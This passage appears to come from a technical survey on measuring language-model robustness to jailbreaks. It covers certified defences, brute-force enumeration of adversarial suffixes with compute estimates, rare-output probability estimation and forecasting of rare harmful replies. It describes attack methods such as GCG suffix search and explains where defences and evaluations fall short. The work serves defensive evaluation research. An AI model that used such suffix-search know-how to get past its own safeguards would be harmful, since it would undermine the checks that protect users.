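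When the attacker could change any token in the request, the average certified number of tokens was about two for a detector based on GPT-4o. A better proof couldn't add much, because by the researchers' count, changing about three tokens removes the harmful meaning from a typical AdvBench request. The result also depends on the low threshold. When the researchers raised it to 0.1 in six representative cases, the average fell to zero.

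These certificates support the claim that no adversarial prompt evades the detector within a few token substitutions of a request it already recognizes. They don't cover inserted or deleted tokens. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to extend the approach by leaving the structural parts of a prompt intact, randomly removing tokens from the rest, and training the model to cope with the gaps. Gradient attacks on Llama 3 then succeeded 1.2% of the time, down from 84.2%. This is encouraging, but the 1.2% was measured by running attacks, and the proof covers only prompts within a certified number of token changes.

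### Testing every short suffix

Testers can try every suffix when the suffixes are very short, so they don't need a proof or a clever search. The table assumes a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one request, and 1,000 GPUs that each test 100 prompts a second.

| Suffix length | Number of suffixes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 32,000 | under a second |
| 2 tokens | 1.0 × 10⁹ | 2.8 hours |
| 3 tokens | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 10 years |
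| 4 tokens | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ | 330,000 years |

A well-funded laboratory could test every two-token suffix, but testing every three-token suffix would take a much larger or faster cluster. A tester could also cover longer suffixes by limiting the vocabulary. The 1,000 most common tokens form a billion three-token suffixes, and 32 chosen tokens form about a billion six-token suffixes.

These times assume greedy decoding. If the model samples its replies, a tester needs about 30,000 replies, all harmless, to be 95% confident that a suffix works less than once in 10,000 tries. This multiplies the work by about as much as adding another token to the suffix would. *BEAVER* (2025) offers a deterministic method for verifying a model's possible replies to a given prompt instead of sampling them, but a tester would have to run it on each of the billion prompts.

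A judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in a million will produce about 1,000 false alarms in a two-token enumeration, few enough for people to read. Missing a harmful reply is worse, because nobody would review it.

If no suffix worked, that would prove that the model has no working suffix of that length for that request, but it wouldn't make it unlikely that some longer suffix works. Suppose one in every $10^{12}$ suffixes worked, whatever the length. There would probably be no working two-token suffix, but about 33 working three-token suffixes and about $10^{78}$ working 20-token suffixes.

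Finding some working suffixes could be more useful than finding none, because testers could then use the complete list to check an attack against known answers. They could limit GCG to two tokens and count how many of the listed suffixes it finds. Unlike the tests on GPT-2, this test would involve real refusals and real harmful replies.

### Estimating how rare an output is

When there are too many inputs to test, researchers can estimate what share of them cause a given output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, set up a benchmark for this with three tiny language models of one, two and four layers. They used eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words. The task was to estimate how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular token.

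To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model on $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, random inputs of each type. That is about four times the number of two-token suffixes in Llama 2's vocabulary. They chose target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model. Random sampling with that budget almost never produces the target token. The measured probabilities are imprecise for the rarest tokens, since an output with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs.

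One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution $q$ that favors the target output, then corrects for having done so. If $p$ is the original distribution, $M(x)$ is the model's output and $t$ is the target, then

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right].$$

If an input is 100 million times more likely under $q$ than under $p$, a success on it gets a weight of only $10^{-8}$. Wu and Hilton built one version of this method by adapting GCG's token swaps into a random walk through the inputs.

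The other approach works without searching for inputs that cause the output. Its main version, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), records the model's final activations on $n$ ordinary inputs and splits each into two parts. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which gives $n^2$ artificial activations, or about 4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs. It then counts how many of these would produce the target output.

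Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches did better than random sampling. But many of the estimates were exactly zero, which makes the error measure infinite. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers, which a tester wouldn't have in practice.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods without that adjustment. For the rarest outputs, importance sampling often found no input that produced the output, so it estimated the probability as zero. QLD avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest outputs. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, nine steps with a one-in-ten chance each make a one-in-a-billion event. This method was less biased than QLD, but its errors varied more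 from token to token.

An importance sampling estimate of zero is as ambiguous as a failed attack, because working inputs may exist that the method didn't find. The activation methods avoid that problem, but they count artificial activations that perhaps no text produces, so a positive estimate doesn't prove that a working input exists.

### Forecasting from the worst queries

Other researchers fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's random replies are harmful. Plain sampling is slow when harmful replies are rare. Angell and colleagues speed it up by sampling from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then using importance sampling to correct for the alteration. With 500 replies, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model.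 It repeatedly shifts sampling effort toward unfinished replies that the model's internal activations suggest will become harmful.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones and colleagues, 2025) uses such probabilities to predict how a model will behave when it receives far more queries than its developer tested. For each test query, the method takes the probability that the model's reply shows the unwanted behavior. It then applies extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, to the highest of these probabilities to predict how high they will go in a larger set of queries.

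As a simplified example, suppose one query in 10 has a probability above $10^{-6}$, one in 100 above $10^{-5}$, and one in 1,000 above $10^{-4}$. If the pattern continues, one in 100,000 will have a probability above 1%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries would probably not see one of these, but could predict how often they occur.

The forecast can be wrong if the pattern changes or if the probabilities for the test queries are inaccurate. Angell and colleagues note that the earlier work had to use hand-crafted stand-ins for each query's risk. They used their own estimates instead and report accurate forecasts of average and worst-case harm on new queries.

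These methods provide good evidence that models can give harmful replies, because they often show that ordinary queries sometimes get them. A low forecast is evidence that harmful replies are rare for queries like those in the test set, but not for an attacker's prompts, which don't come from that set. Angell and colleagues found that even rewriting a query without adversarial intent could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

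### Why a tiny probability doesn't stop an attacker

If $D$ is the distribution of inputs and $S_L$ the set of adversarial suffixes of length $L$, the estimated quantity is

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[x\in S_L] = \sum_{x\in S_L} D(x).$$

An attacker needs only one member $x$ of $S_L$, however small $D(x)$ is. A jailbreak posted online might have probability $10^{-60}$ under a distribution of random words, but anyone who copies it can use it on the first try.

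If every 20-token suffix is equally likely under $D$, a single working suffix makes the probability of drawing one at least $1/32{,}000^{20}$, or about $10^{-90}$. Proving that the probability is lower than this would therefore prove that no suffix works. The benchmark's probabilities go down to $10^{-9}$, which is about the threshold for two-token suffixes but 81 orders of magnitude too high for 20-token ones.

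If at least one suffix in $10^9$ works, finding one is also feasible, because the cluster in the table would do so by random guessing in under three hours on average. A GCG run that fails on the same model has therefore missed prompts that random guessing could find.

When the probability is much lower, estimating it doesn't show how hard the search is. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code. Each possible output has a probability of about $2^{-256}$, which is easy to work out, but no known method can find an input that produces a chosen output. If the model complied only after one particular 256-bit password, the probability would be the same, but anyone who knew the password could make it comply at once.

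Wu and Hilton hope that developers will eventually train models to lower the estimate directly. With importance sampling, this is essentially adversarial training, because the method has to find inputs that cause the output. Training with an activation method such as QLD wouldn't depend on finding them, but QLD assumes that two parts of the activations are independent. Training could lower the estimate by making that assumption less accurate, even if the same prompts still cause the output.
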